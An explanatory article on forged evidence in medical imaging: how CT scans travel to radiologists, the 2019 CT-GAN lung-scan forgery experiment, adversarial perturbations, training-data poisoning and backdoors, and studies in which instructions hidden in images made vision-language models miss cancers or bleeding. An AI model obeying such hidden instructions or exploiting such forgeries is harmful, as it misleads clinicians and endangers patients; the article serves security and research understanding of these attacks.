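# Forged evidence: attacks on the sensors and data that AI systems and human reviewers rely on

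## How evidence travels from a sensor to a reviewer

Forged evidence is data that someone has deliberately altered, or swapped for other data, so that it supports a false conclusion. It is a problem wherever a person or an AI system has to rely on records and measurements because direct inspection is impossible or too slow. For example, a radiologist judges a lung from an image, and a program that monitors an AI agent judges the agent's conduct from a log. An *overseer* is the person or AI system that judges the evidence and whose judgement decides what happens next. Even a very competent overseer can reach the wrong answer if someone forged the evidence before it arrived. Medical imaging is a good field for studying this because public documents describe the route from patient to image in detail and researchers have published experiments on altered scans.

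### One scan, from the patient to the treatment

A doctor who wants to rule out lung cancer in a man with a persistent cough might order a CT (computed tomography) scan. The scanner passes X-rays through his chest from many angles, and a computer uses the measurements to construct a stack of cross-sectional images that together form a three-dimensional picture. The procedure is routine. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), a paper on forging lung scans, puts the number of CT scans in the United States in 2016 at about 79 million.

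The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the usual path of such a scan in a 2020 security guide for hospitals, *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*. The doctor's order goes into the radiology department's scheduling system, which produces a worklist for the scanner. A technologist selects the entry from the list, positions the patient and runs the scan from a control workstation, where software turns the raw X-ray measurements into images. The technologist checks the images, may add a note, and sends them to the PACS.

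Hospitals store medical images in a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which delivers them to viewers. The PACS receives and stores the images as DICOM files. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard file format and transfer protocol for medical images, and each file holds the picture together with details such as the patient's name and the date of the scan. The standard dates from 1993, and almost every radiology device now uses it. According to DICOM's own overview, billions of DICOM images are in clinical use.

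A radiologist then opens the scan in viewing software, which fetches the files over the hospital network. A diagnostic AI model may read the same files and mark suspicious spots. If the radiologist finds a small nodule, they describe it in a written report, which goes to the doctor who ordered the scan. The doctor and patient then decide whether to operate, scan again later, or do nothing.

The *evidence chain* is the path from the thing measured to the overseer, through the sensor, processing, transfer, storage and display. Each stage works from the output of an earlier one, so a stage can work correctly and still produce a wrong result if its input was wrong.

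| Stage | What happens there | What has to be true already |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Detectors measure the X-rays that pass through the chest | The right patient is on the table and the machine is in working order |
| Control workstation | Software computes the images and the technologist checks them | The measurements are genuine and the worklist entry belongs to this patient |
| Network | Hospital machines pass DICOM files to one another | The sending machine holds the genuine images |
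| PACS | The archive stores the files and later delivers them | The files that arrived match the files that left the workstation |
| Viewing software | The program draws the images on a screen | The files have stayed the same in storage and on the way to the screen |
| Radiologist or diagnostic model | The reader looks for disease | The images match the patient's body |
| Treating doctor | The doctor chooses a treatment | The radiologist read this patient's genuine scan, and read it correctly |

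The technologist's check comes closer than any other step in the chain to comparing the image with the patient, but its main use is to catch poor images. Everyone who handles the image after that could work in another building, and some do. NIST's guide, for example, includes a scenario in which outside specialists read a hospital's scans remotely.

DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), the part of the standard that deals with security, states that two systems that agree to exchange images also agree to some level of trust in each other, mainly to keep the data they hold secret and intact. The standard provides ways for machines to authenticate each other and to detect tampering with messages between them, but these are optional, and a hospital that trusts its own network may leave them off. Even when switched on, they protect scans only in transit. A secure link between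 the control workstation and the PACS can show that a scan arrived as it was sent, but not whether it was altered on the workstation beforehand. The standard assumes that whoever runs each system has secured it.

Early systems relied even more on trust. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) notes that until 2004 the standard gave a diagnostic workstation no way to pass on the identity of the user requesting an image. Security plans still tend to leave out the start of the chain. NIST's guide to image archives covers the scanners' network connections but leaves each hospital to assess the risks inside its particular scanners. That is a sensible limit for a guide about archives, but a hospital could follow the guide closely and still be protecting a scan that was false from the start.

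### Why the treating doctor inherits the error

The treating doctor is furthest from the measurement, though she may know the patient better than anyone else in the chain. In straightforward cases the report is the only communication she gets from the radiologist, and she may plan the next step without opening the images, according to *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, a qualitative study of hospital consultants. *Radiology report*, a survey of referring physicians in Brazil, cites European guidance warning that the conclusion may be the only part of a report that anyone reads.

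A radiology report condenses many images into a few sentences. The phrase "small nodule, right upper lobe" reads the same whether the nodule grew in the lung or someone drew it into the image file. Any trace of the editing stays in the image, which is stored in the PACS (the hospital's image archive), so a doctor who has only the report can't check for it.

In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a survey of neuroradiologists and the clinical specialists who work with them, nearly all the specialists reported that they usually or always review the images themselves. A fresh reading by a second trained person can catch a radiologist's mistake, but it is a much weaker safeguard against a forgery, because the specialist opens the same stored file and sees the same nodule. The same is true of meetings where several specialists discuss a difficult case, and of a diagnostic model that reads the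 scan alongside the radiologist. Additional readers add no new information about the lung unless one of them brings some from elsewhere, such as an older scan or a biopsy.

Other evidence of that kind often exists, but a doctor can't count on it. Mirsky and colleagues note that doctors may treat patients based on a scan alone, because some findings look obvious or call for immediate surgery. They add that some real conditions, including some breast cancers and knee cartilage injuries, don't show up on other tests. A doctor who knows this can reasonably believe the scan when another test disagrees with it.

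### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Computer security distinguishes three properties that data can lose, all defined in the US Security Rule for electronic health records (*Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, eCFR, 2003). Data have *confidentiality* if unauthorised people and programs cannot see them, *availability* if authorised people can access them on demand, and *integrity* if nobody has altered or destroyed them without authority.

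The lung scan shows how these differ. If a thief copies it, the patient loses some privacy, but the scan is still accurate and his treatment can go ahead. If criminals lock the archive and demand a ransom, treatment stops, and everyone in the hospital knows within minutes that something is wrong. If someone adds a nodule to the scan, the file opens normally, the right people have access to it, and the hospital continues preparing for the wrong operation. This is an *integrity attack*, which means deliberately changing or replacing data so that the evidence supports a false conclusion. Encrypting the scan after it has been forged keeps it secret but doesn't correct it.

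The words "without authority" matter in the definition of integrity because hospitals routinely make legitimate changes to their image archives. Routine cases in NIST's guide include rejecting a poor-quality image, correcting a scan that a technologist filed under the wrong worklist entry, and removing images at the end of their retention period. A change therefore doesn't prove that an attack occurred. An unchanged scan can also be wrong, since an image of the wrong patient can remain unaltered in the archive for years.

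Mirsky and colleagues blame the poor state of health-care security partly on policies that mostly address privacy, meaning who may see the data, and neglect integrity and availability. This claim needs some qualification for US law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the statute behind the Security Rule, names integrity alongside confidentiality, according to a summary by HHS, the US health department. The Security Rule requires hospitals to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability.

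The rule goes into more detail on controlling access to data than on protecting its integrity. Among the technical safeguards, the access control standard comes with four specific measures, such as a unique identifier for each user and automatic logoff. The integrity standard comes with one, an electronic mechanism to confirm that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. Many of the rule's administrative measures also deal with access, including who may have it, how the hospital grants it, and what happens to it when an employee leaves. The integrity measure is also only "addressable", which means that a hospital must adopt it if it is reasonable and appropriate there, and must otherwise document why not and use an equivalent where that is reasonable. This label is weak evidence that the rule gives integrity less weight, because encryption, the classic privacy measure, is addressable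 too in the eCFR text.

Part of the reason is historical. The Security Rule was developed alongside a separate HIPAA Privacy Rule, and in its commentary on the two, HHS said that protecting privacy depends in large part on security measures. Privacy was the purpose that everyone already recognised. There is also a decent practical argument for the emphasis, since a person who cannot reach a file cannot alter it, so access controls also protect integrity. That argument fails when the forger is an employee with a valid login, or when malicious software is already running on a machine inside the network.

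Another reason, which is more of an inference, is that integrity failures can go unnoticed. Stolen records turn up for sale and a locked archive halts a hospital, but an altered scan that fools its readers leads to no complaint or incident report. NIST's risk assessment partly fits this pattern. NIST rates the likelihood of unauthorised changes to stored data as moderate, and the likelihood of every threat it lists under confidentiality and availability as high. But it also warns that clinicians may not detect the alteration, and it rates the resulting risk, that a patient is misdiagnosed from the changed image, as high. NIST presents these ratings as samples, and they concern a laboratory model of a hospital, so they don't measure how often anyone tampers with scans.

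The rules are still changing. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reported an update of the Privacy Rule in November 2026. The Security Rule revision that the department proposed in January 2025 is no longer on its current agenda and will wait until at least July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health-record software. The 2003 framework, with its single addressable check for altered records, remains in force for now.

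### What can an overseer conclude?

A radiologist who suspects a scan is forged can ask the patient to come back for another, but a good forgery gives no reason for suspicion. When an overseer cannot inspect the thing itself or get a new measurement, its confidence has to come from marks in the evidence, records of how the evidence reached it, or other evidence that arrived by a separate route. Describing how much confidence each of these deserves requires a few technical terms.

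A *generative model* is a machine-learning system that learns patterns from examples and produces new examples that resemble them. One trained on lung scans can fill in a plausible patch of tissue or produce a whole scan of a patient who doesn't exist.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. If a hospital computes the hash when a scan is made and again when a radiologist opens it, a mismatch shows that the file has changed. This comparison doesn't help if the forger could also replace the stored hash. Digital signatures address that weakness with a secret key. A matching hash is also not evidence that the scan was accurate when the hospital computed the first hash.

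Doctors use *sensitivity* and *specificity* to describe tests for disease. For forgery, sensitivity is the share of forgeries that a reader or detector flags, and specificity is the share of authentic items left unflagged. A detector that flags 90 of 100 forged scans and leaves 950 of 1,000 authentic scans unflagged has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

The probability that a flagged scan is forged depends on both figures and on the *base rate*, the share of all examined items that are forged. Researchers usually set a high base rate in their experiments because they need enough forgeries to measure anything. The base rate in a working hospital's archive is presumably far lower.

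## Forged evidence and other ways an input can mislead

A scan can be false because someone forged it, the detector was faulty or it was misfiled. A diagnostic model can also give a wrong answer about an accurate scan. These failures need different defences, so the term *integrity attack* needs a definition narrow enough to distinguish them. An integrity attack on evidence occurs when someone changes or replaces data in the evidence chain, intending the result to mislead, and the result would lead a competent reader who took it at face value to a false conclusion about the thing measured.

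"Data" includes the name and date on an image, so a genuine chest image with the wrong patient's name on it is false evidence. The definition doesn't depend on permission, because a technologist who is allowed to edit files can still forge one. It mentions a competent reader because some attacks exploit the quirks of a particular model. If a radiologist can still read the altered file correctly, the evidence is sound and the attack is on the model.

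In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish manipulated diagnostic evidence from deliberate health disinformation and accidental model error. They also point out that material isn't misleading merely because a machine made it. A generated lung scan in a radiology course deceives nobody if the teacher labels it as generated.

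Two questions sort most cases: whom does the input mislead, and where does the falsehood enter?

| Case | Where the falsehood enters | Whom it misleads | Integrity attack on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease drawn into a scan or erased from it | Processing, transfer or storage | Model and human | Yes |
| Small perturbation aimed at a model | Any stage before the model reads the file | Model | No, the visible content is still accurate |
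| Instruction hidden in an image | Any stage before the model reads the file | Vision-language model | No, the visible anatomy is still accurate |
| Poisoned training data | The model's training, outside the scan's evidence chain | Model | No, the scan is untouched |
| Genuine image under the wrong patient | Worklist or archive | Model and human | Only if deliberate |
| Old data replayed as current | Transfer or storage | Model and human | Yes |
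| True records left out | Transfer or storage | Model and human | Yes, if the rest passes for a complete set |
| Staged scene, recorded faithfully | In front of the sensor | Model and human | No, the data are a true recording |
| Honest sensor failure | Sensor | Often both | No, nobody intended it |

### Changes that mislead both readers

The forged lung scans in the CT-GAN experiment are an example of altered content. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues did something similar with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained a diagnostic model on most of a set of images from 1,284 women, then used generative models to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images and remove it from cancerous ones. At the higher of two resolutions, the altered images reversed the model's diagnosis in 251 (69.1%) of the 363 cases it had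 originally got right. Removing cancerous tissue reversed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319.

In one sense the model was working properly. Zhou and colleagues labelled each altered image according to what it now appeared to show, and measured how well the model's scores matched those labels. They used the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the altered ones, so the model told forged cancer from forged health more reliably than it told real cancer from real health. At the lower resolution the figures were 0.82 and 0.79. The 0.94 may partly reflect the set-up, because the network that trained the forging model had nearly the same design as the diagnostic model. Still, a more accurate diagnostic model would not necessarily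 resist such a forgery any better, and might be more likely to give the diagnosis the forger intended.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at an even mix of real and altered images, and caught between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. They judged only whether each image was real, so the study doesn't show how often a forgery would have changed a diagnosis.

### Changes that mislead only the model

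An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, calculated to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers usually set a limit, written ε, on how much any single pixel may change. On a common scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.004 is about one step between the 256 grey levels in an ordinary digital photograph. Such small changes are usually thought to work because much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, so thousands of them pushing the same way can add up to a large change in its output.

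*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) tested such attacks on three models that looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The models' accuracy on unaltered images was 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, respectively. With full access to the models and an ε of 0.02, the researchers reduced all three to 0%, and the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. When the researchers instead calculated the changes on a separately trained model of the same design, accuracy fell to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%. They judged the changes invisible to a human but reported no formal test with readers. Finlayson and others warned of these attacks in *Science* the following year.

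Later results vary more. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments in which models were right on only 6.4% of MRI images, 23.9% of mammograms and 25.6% of CT images at an ε of 0.004. But in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, a model that combined images with written reports stayed accurate under changes too small to see, and became much less accurate only under far larger ones. That experiment used a simple, one-step attack, so a stronger attack might have done more damage. The written reports may also have helped by giving the model a second source of information.

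The same study also attacked the reports by replacing words with supposed synonyms. One altered report that changed the model's answer contained the phrase "cold-shoulder megacardia", which a doctor would notice. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, described the security of models built specially for medicine as largely unexplored.

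*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current final taxonomy of attacks on AI models, defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying some of a model's training examples. The attacker can then leave the patient's scan unaltered. In a *backdoor* attack, however, the attacker also adds a particular pattern to the later input, which makes the poisoned model give a wrong answer.

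Poisoning can affect many patients at once, particularly if hospitals train a model together. *Secure yet fragile* examines *federated learning*, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging patient data, and warns that harmful changes made at one site can spread to the others through the shared model. A radiologist who reads a scan without the model is unaffected. Checking the scan for tampering wouldn't reveal the problem, because the attack alters the model and leaves the scan unchanged.

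### Instructions hidden in an image

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in words. It is built to follow instructions, and it can follow one in an image as well as those in the user's request. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides an instruction in material that the model processes.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether injected instructions could make models overlook cancer in medical images. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photography. They asked four general-purpose models to describe the images with and without the injected instructions, and made a total of 594 attacks. Some of the instructions were hard for a person to notice.

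The share of cancers missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Even the starting rates were high, given that the researchers had chosen visually obvious cancers. Every image contained a cancer, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 surgical video clips and eight kinds of task, such as spotting a sponge left in the body. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80% of the time without an attack and 50% when misleading text stayed on screen throughout. GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

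A smaller test used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. Injected text could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On the clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL dropped from 70% correct to 3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 90% to 67%. When the researchers asked the models to assess colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict, those intermediate answers also went wrong. Zhang and colleagues infer that the attack corrupts the model's perception and doesn't just override its final answer. That is plausible, but a model's written steps may not accurately reflect how it reached its conclusion.

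The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so these error rates shouldn't be read as current. One defence that Clusmann and colleagues tried may offer a more lasting lesson. A second copy of the model checked the first one's answer and looked for malicious content in the image. This didn't help three of the four models. The checker received the same image, including the hidden instruction. A different defence, a request to behave ethically, cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

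### Genuine data, false conclusion

A forger can mislead a reviewer without altering an image. If someone puts a healthy man's scan in a sick man's record, every pixel is authentic, but the conclusion is still wrong. Hospitals have procedures to correct this when it is an accidental filing error, but a deliberate swap is an integrity attack by substitution.

As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues suggest checking whose body an image shows, since retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the same patient's earlier ones, or search the archive for the same body under another name. The first check wouldn't work for a new patient, who has no earlier images. Neither check would catch a perturbation, which leaves the identifying features in place.

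*Replay* means presenting old data as current. Suppose someone delivers last year's clear scan as today's, and the patient has developed a tumour since. Comparing the scan with earlier images gives false reassurance, because it does show the right patient. A search for duplicates would expose an exact copy, since measurement noise makes any two separate scans of the same chest differ. If the search finds no match, the overseer needs evidence of when the scanner recorded the image, from a source that the forger can't rewrite.

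An input can also mislead because the scene in front of the sensor was staged. For example, a healthy brother could lie in the scanner in the patient's place, and a technologist could enter the patient's name in good faith. The scanner would then record the brother's chest accurately, and nobody would need to alter the file. This falls outside the definition of an integrity attack because nobody has changed or replaced any data, but the treating doctor still receives a misleading scan. When the system under observation does the staging, it is a form of measurement tampering.

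Another kind of staging misleads only models. Finlayson and colleagues tested *adversarial patches*, which are conspicuous patterns that work on almost any image. When the attacker had full access to the models, the patches brought accuracy below 1% on all three tasks. Patches made from ordinary pictures of the target condition left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%. Because a patch doesn't depend on the particular image, an attacker could introduce it before the image exists, and a hash taken at capture would protect a picture that was already compromised. A person would probably notice the patch, as Zhou and colleagues say of sticker-like attacks in general.

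Sensors can also produce misleading images when nobody has tampered with them. A badly calibrated detector can produce a streak that looks like disease, or blur a nodule until it disappears. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, study how AI models cope with such defects. A faulty image may mislead as badly as a forged one, but a forger can also choose which patients to target and adapt to the hospital's checks. Repeating a scan on another machine is a good remedy for a faulty detector, but it may not help against a forger who can alter files from both machines.

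### Where the NIST taxonomy stops

In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to break a model's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. For generative models they add misuse. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model perform badly and produce the outputs the attacker wants. This definition concerns the model's behaviour, whereas an integrity attack on evidence concerns the data. If a poisoned model misreads a genuine scan, that is an integrity violation under the NIST definition, although the evidence is intact. A radiologist who reads a forged scan without any AI has been given false evidence, but the taxonomy doesn't cover this case because no model is involved.

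It is less clear how to classify an attack in which a model reports a nodule that someone drew into the image. The case resembles *evasion*, the NIST class for inputs that an attacker modifies after the model is in use. But the taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and a model that reports a nodule when the image shows one is working correctly. Breaking into an archive to change the file is closer to an ordinary cyberattack, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies. They also exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Their index of attack types has no entry for replay, omission, misfiled images or staged scenes.

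These limits are sensible for a catalogue of attacks on models, but a hospital that used the catalogue as a checklist for false evidence would miss much of it. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition for comment in November. The draft focuses on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions, and adds an index of attacks on them.

### Hard cases

A CT file contains a wider range of values than a screen can usefully show at once, so the viewing software displays only part of that range, and radiologists constantly adjust the contrast to change which part they see. A setting that suits bone can hide a faint lung nodule, although the file hasn't changed and another reader can choose a different setting. A diagnostic model that works from the stored values may still flag the nodule, so this is an unusual case where only the human is misled.

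Choosing a poor setting by mistake is an error, but choosing it to hide the lesion and sending the surgeon only the resulting picture is an integrity attack, because it replaces the data with a version meant to mislead. The two pictures could be identical, so an investigator can't always tell an attack from a mistake by examining the image alone, and would need to know who made it and why.

AI reconstruction raises a similar difficulty. Some systems use a neural network to turn raw scanner measurements into an image, often to make the scan quicker or use less radiation. The network fills gaps with whatever its training makes likely, and it can draw a detail that isn't in the patient or smooth away one that is. This is a processing error as long as everyone involved treats the image as an honest estimate. It becomes an integrity attack if somebody knows that a detail is invented and presents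 it as measured. Baydili and colleagues similarly say that generative models can fabricate content without human-like intent to deceive, but that a person who presents the fabrication as genuine evidence may be spreading disinformation. Comparing the stored image with the one that left the workstation wouldn't expose the invented detail, because both would contain it.

*Selective omission* can mislead an overseer even when everything she sees is true. If a patient has five scans over three years and someone deletes the two that show a nodule growing, each remaining file is genuine, but the doctor wrongly believes she has the full series. Removing records is an integrity attack when someone does it to mislead an overseer who has reason to think the set is complete. A hospital that discards old images under a published retention policy is not committing an attack.

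Finlayson and colleagues describe a related trick in medical billing, where a provider can choose codes that are each truthful but together bring in an abnormally high payment. An overseer can't catch either practice by checking each item separately. To detect missing scans or log entries, the overseer needs an independent record of how many there should be.

### What a human check adds

When an attack misleads only the model, a radiologist who reads the same image will tend to disagree with the model, which is a warning. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch perturbations this way, because the model's diagnosis doesn't fit what is visible in the image. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that humans double-check critical decisions. Neither study tested how well such a check works in a clinic, but it presumably works best if the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the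 model's answer.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that a human reviewer might miss an attack that uses borderline images. Specialists often disagree about such images anyway, so the model's wrong answer would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. There is also no human check if nobody reads the image. They note that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first computer-vision program to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

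A forged file misleads the human reviewer and the model alike, so they no longer disagree. Suppose a radiologist overlooks one visible nodule in ten. If a perturbation makes the model miss every nodule, she still finds nine out of ten. If someone erases the nodules from the files, she and the model both find none, and their agreement seems to confirm that the patients have no nodules.

A reviewer may still notice something odd about the image, as the mammogram readers sometimes did, or know something about the patient that isn't in the file. Zhou and colleagues expect medical history and older scans to reveal when someone has replaced an entire image. They consider a targeted change to a real image harder to catch, partly because the rest of the picture still matches the patient.

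## The 2019 experiment with tampered lung scans

Mirsky and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on forged medical scans and presented it in August 2019 at the USENIX Security Symposium, an academic computer security conference. A generative model redrew a small region of a real CT scan to blend in with its surroundings. It either added a nodule that looked cancerous (an *injection*) or erased a real one (a *removal*). Three radiologists and a diagnostic model then read the scans.

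The 2019 experiment shows that a fairly early system could already fool trained readers. Generative models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is best read as history, but researchers still use its scans. *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, August 2026) tested a new forgery detector on them.

Mirsky and colleagues describe themselves as the first to tamper with three-dimensional scans in this way. Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) had tampered with medical images a little earlier. In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, they used a generative model to add and remove signs of cancer in mammograms, and asked three radiologists to judge the results. These radiologists knew from the start that a computer had modified some of the images. The lung experiment also tested readers who did not know about the tampering, which is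 much closer to the situation in a hospital.

### One trial before the warning and one after

The three radiologists had two, five and seven years of experience. The diagnostic model was a prize-winning program that screens scans for lung cancer. In the *blind trial*, the readers diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the set contained forgeries. Thirty of the scans had fake cancers injected, 30 had real cancers removed, and 20 were authentic.

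Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. In this *open trial*, the radiologists had to identify fake nodules and places where real ones had been removed. Half of the 20 scans were forgeries, according to *Hospital viruses*, an April 2019 Washington Post article reposted by the researchers' university, Ben-Gurion.

The blind trial measured whether a forgery changes the diagnosis when radiologists don't suspect one, and the open trial measured whether they can recognise a forgery once warned. The open trial had to come last because radiologists can't forget a warning. The researchers later released both sets of scans. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Deepfakes* (2020) lists real cancers as well as healthy lungs among the authentic scans, so a warned radiologist couldn't do well by calling every nodule fake.

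### What the readers diagnosed in the blind trial

The injections worked almost every time. The three radiologists each read all 30 injected scans and diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings. The model reported cancer in all 30 scans. Removals worked nearly as well. The radiologists called the scan clean in 81 of 90 readings, as did the model in 26 of 30 scans.

The radiologists reported what the altered scans showed, so they weren't being careless. One participant, Nancy Boniel, told the Washington Post that she was "quite shocked" by the results and felt she had lost the tools she needed to do her work.

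According to the article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, the radiologists recommended follow-up treatment and a referral to a specialist for every patient whose scan showed cancerous nodules, and an immediate biopsy or other surgery for at least a third of them. Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher who was not involved, said in the same article that doctors take several more steps before they operate on a cancer patient or prescribe radiation or chemotherapy. Those steps make it less likely that a forged nodule would lead to cancer treatment, but one of them is a biopsy, which has its own risks. Dameff added that the patient would still go through the distress of a possible cancer diagnosis and might have trouble with insurance.

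The figures for removals are harder to interpret than those for injections. Radiologists overlook some real cancers in ordinary work, so they might have called a few of the 30 scans clean even if nobody had altered them. A stricter experiment would give the original scans to one group of radiologists and the altered versions to a comparable group, and attribute only the difference in their results to the tampering. The nine readings in which a radiologist did not call the scan clean also don't show that anyone noticed the tampering, because the radiologist may have found a different suspicious spot.

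### Why the published percentages disagree

Mirsky and colleagues give more than one set of figures for their results. In one place they state that injections fooled the radiologists 99% of the time and removals 94%, and in another they give 99.2% and 95.8%. For the open trial they give either 60% and 87% or 70% and 90%. The differences may come from counting the model as a fourth reader. The lower figure for each result fits the three radiologists alone, and the higher one fits the radiologists and the model pooled.

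| Forgeries that fooled the readers | Radiologists alone | Radiologists and model pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Injections, blind trial | 99% (89 of 90) | 99.2% (119 of 120) |
| Removals, blind trial | 94% (85 of 90) | 95.8% (115 of 120) |
| Injections, open trial | 60% (9 of 15) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Removals, open trial | 87% (13 of 15) | 90% (18 of 20) |

The counts in brackets, except for the 89 of 90, are reconstructed from the percentages. If they are right, the pooled figures for the open trial are misleading because they combine the radiologists' results with a diagnostic model's. A warning can't affect the model, so including it makes the warned radiologists look easier to fool than they were.

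The removal figures also have a discrepancy that pooling doesn't explain. The detailed counts for the blind trial are 81 of 90 for the radiologists (90%) and 26 of 30 for the model (87%). Neither these percentages nor the pooled figure of 89% match the headline figures. Mirsky and colleagues also write that the forgeries fooled the model 100% of the time. That is true of the injections, but by their own count the model did not classify four of the 30 removal scans as clean.

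An earlier draft offers a possible explanation. In that draft, Mirsky and colleagues reported that radiologists missed 96% of the removed cancers, and said the evaluation was still under way. They also described 50 tampered and 50 authentic scans, whereas the two final trials together used 70 tampered and 30 authentic. The published text may mix percentages from different stages of the work, or from different ways of scoring a scan. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the UCI description of the released data mentions the scans and the correct answers but not the radiologists' answers.

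The detailed counts are the safest figures to cite because they at least let a reader see the total behind each percentage. The main result holds in every version of the figures, with removals fooling the radiologists in at least nine readings out of ten. But the confusion has spread to later work. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, give 99.2% as the figure for the radiologists. Pontorno and colleagues write that the forgeries could fool "commercial" diagnostic systems, although Mirsky and colleagues tested a single prize-winning model.

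### What the warning changed

Once they knew about the tampering, the radiologists caught some of the injections. If 60% still fooled them, they recognised about six out of 15, a sensitivity of 40%. They recognised only about two out of 15 removals, or 13%. These estimates are very rough, because even if the 15 readings were independent, which they weren't, a 95% confidence interval for the 60% would run from about 32% to 84%.

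Sensitivity can also overstate the skill of a suspicious radiologist, since someone who calls every nodule fake will catch every injection. The radiologists' overall accuracy was 61% on injections and 39% on removals. The 39% covers every judgement they made about tissue that looked healthy, and it could fall so far below half because they often suspected a removal where nothing was missing. They correctly identified only two of 30 removals. (This is compatible with the headline figure of two out of 15 if that figure counts scans and the scans had an average of two erased nodules each.) The radiologists also had little confidence in their answers.

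The warning made the radiologists more suspicious without making them much better at telling forged scans from authentic ones. They raised many false alarms and still missed most of the removals. A radiologist who doubts a genuine cancer may delay needed treatment, and one who suspects a removal in a healthy lung may order an unnecessary scan. Warnings seemed more useful in later work on wholly synthetic X-rays, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, a 2026 news release from the Radiological Society of North America.

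### Why removals are harder to notice

A radiologist looking for cancer will find an injected nodule, enlarge it, and study its edges and how it joins the surrounding tissue. Any flaw in the forgery is therefore where the radiologist is already looking. After a removal there is no nodule to study, so the radiologist would have to search ordinary-looking tissue for a patch that is slightly wrong. A CT scan of the lungs can contain more than 157 million voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Radiologists train to find disease, and presumably get very little practice at finding places that look too healthy.

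A forger also has less to get wrong when removing a cancer, because the result only has to look unremarkable, while an injected cancer has to look believable in that spot. Detection software has similar trouble with removals, which suggests that human attention isn't the whole explanation. Pontorno and colleagues note that one detector, which learns without labelled forgeries, works well on injections but struggles with removals because the redrawn area is statistically close to healthy tissue.

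The evidence that removals are harder to recognise than injections comes from the open trial, where the radiologists were looking for forgeries. It is thin, because it rests on three people and a handful of altered scans. The blind trial doesn't contradict it, although injections fooled the radiologists in 89 readings and removals in only 81, because those counts measure how often the forgery produced the false diagnosis. A removal can fail to do that without anyone suspecting it, for instance if the scan contains another nodule.

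In mammograms, by contrast, Becker and colleagues thought that the lesions their model added looked somewhat more realistic than its removals, though they did not measure this separately. When they repeated the experiment at a higher resolution, their three radiologists recognised both kinds of altered image very well, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.97, where 0.5 would be guessing. The model had left visible grid-like marks, and by then the radiologists knew roughly what marks to expect. The type of image may also matter, because many lung nodules are surrounded by dark, air-filled tissue, which is probably easier to imitate than dense, overlapping breast tissue. It is reasonable to expect removals to be harder to notice than additions in lung scans, but not to assume the same of every kind of medical image.

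Removing a cancer from a scan is also more dangerous than adding one because doctors are less likely to discover the error. A false cancer leads to more tests, and a biopsy of healthy tissue or a scan on another machine may expose the mistake. When a real cancer has been removed from the scan, the patient goes home and nobody has a reason to repeat the test. By the time the patient develops symptoms or is scanned for another reason, the disease may have spread.

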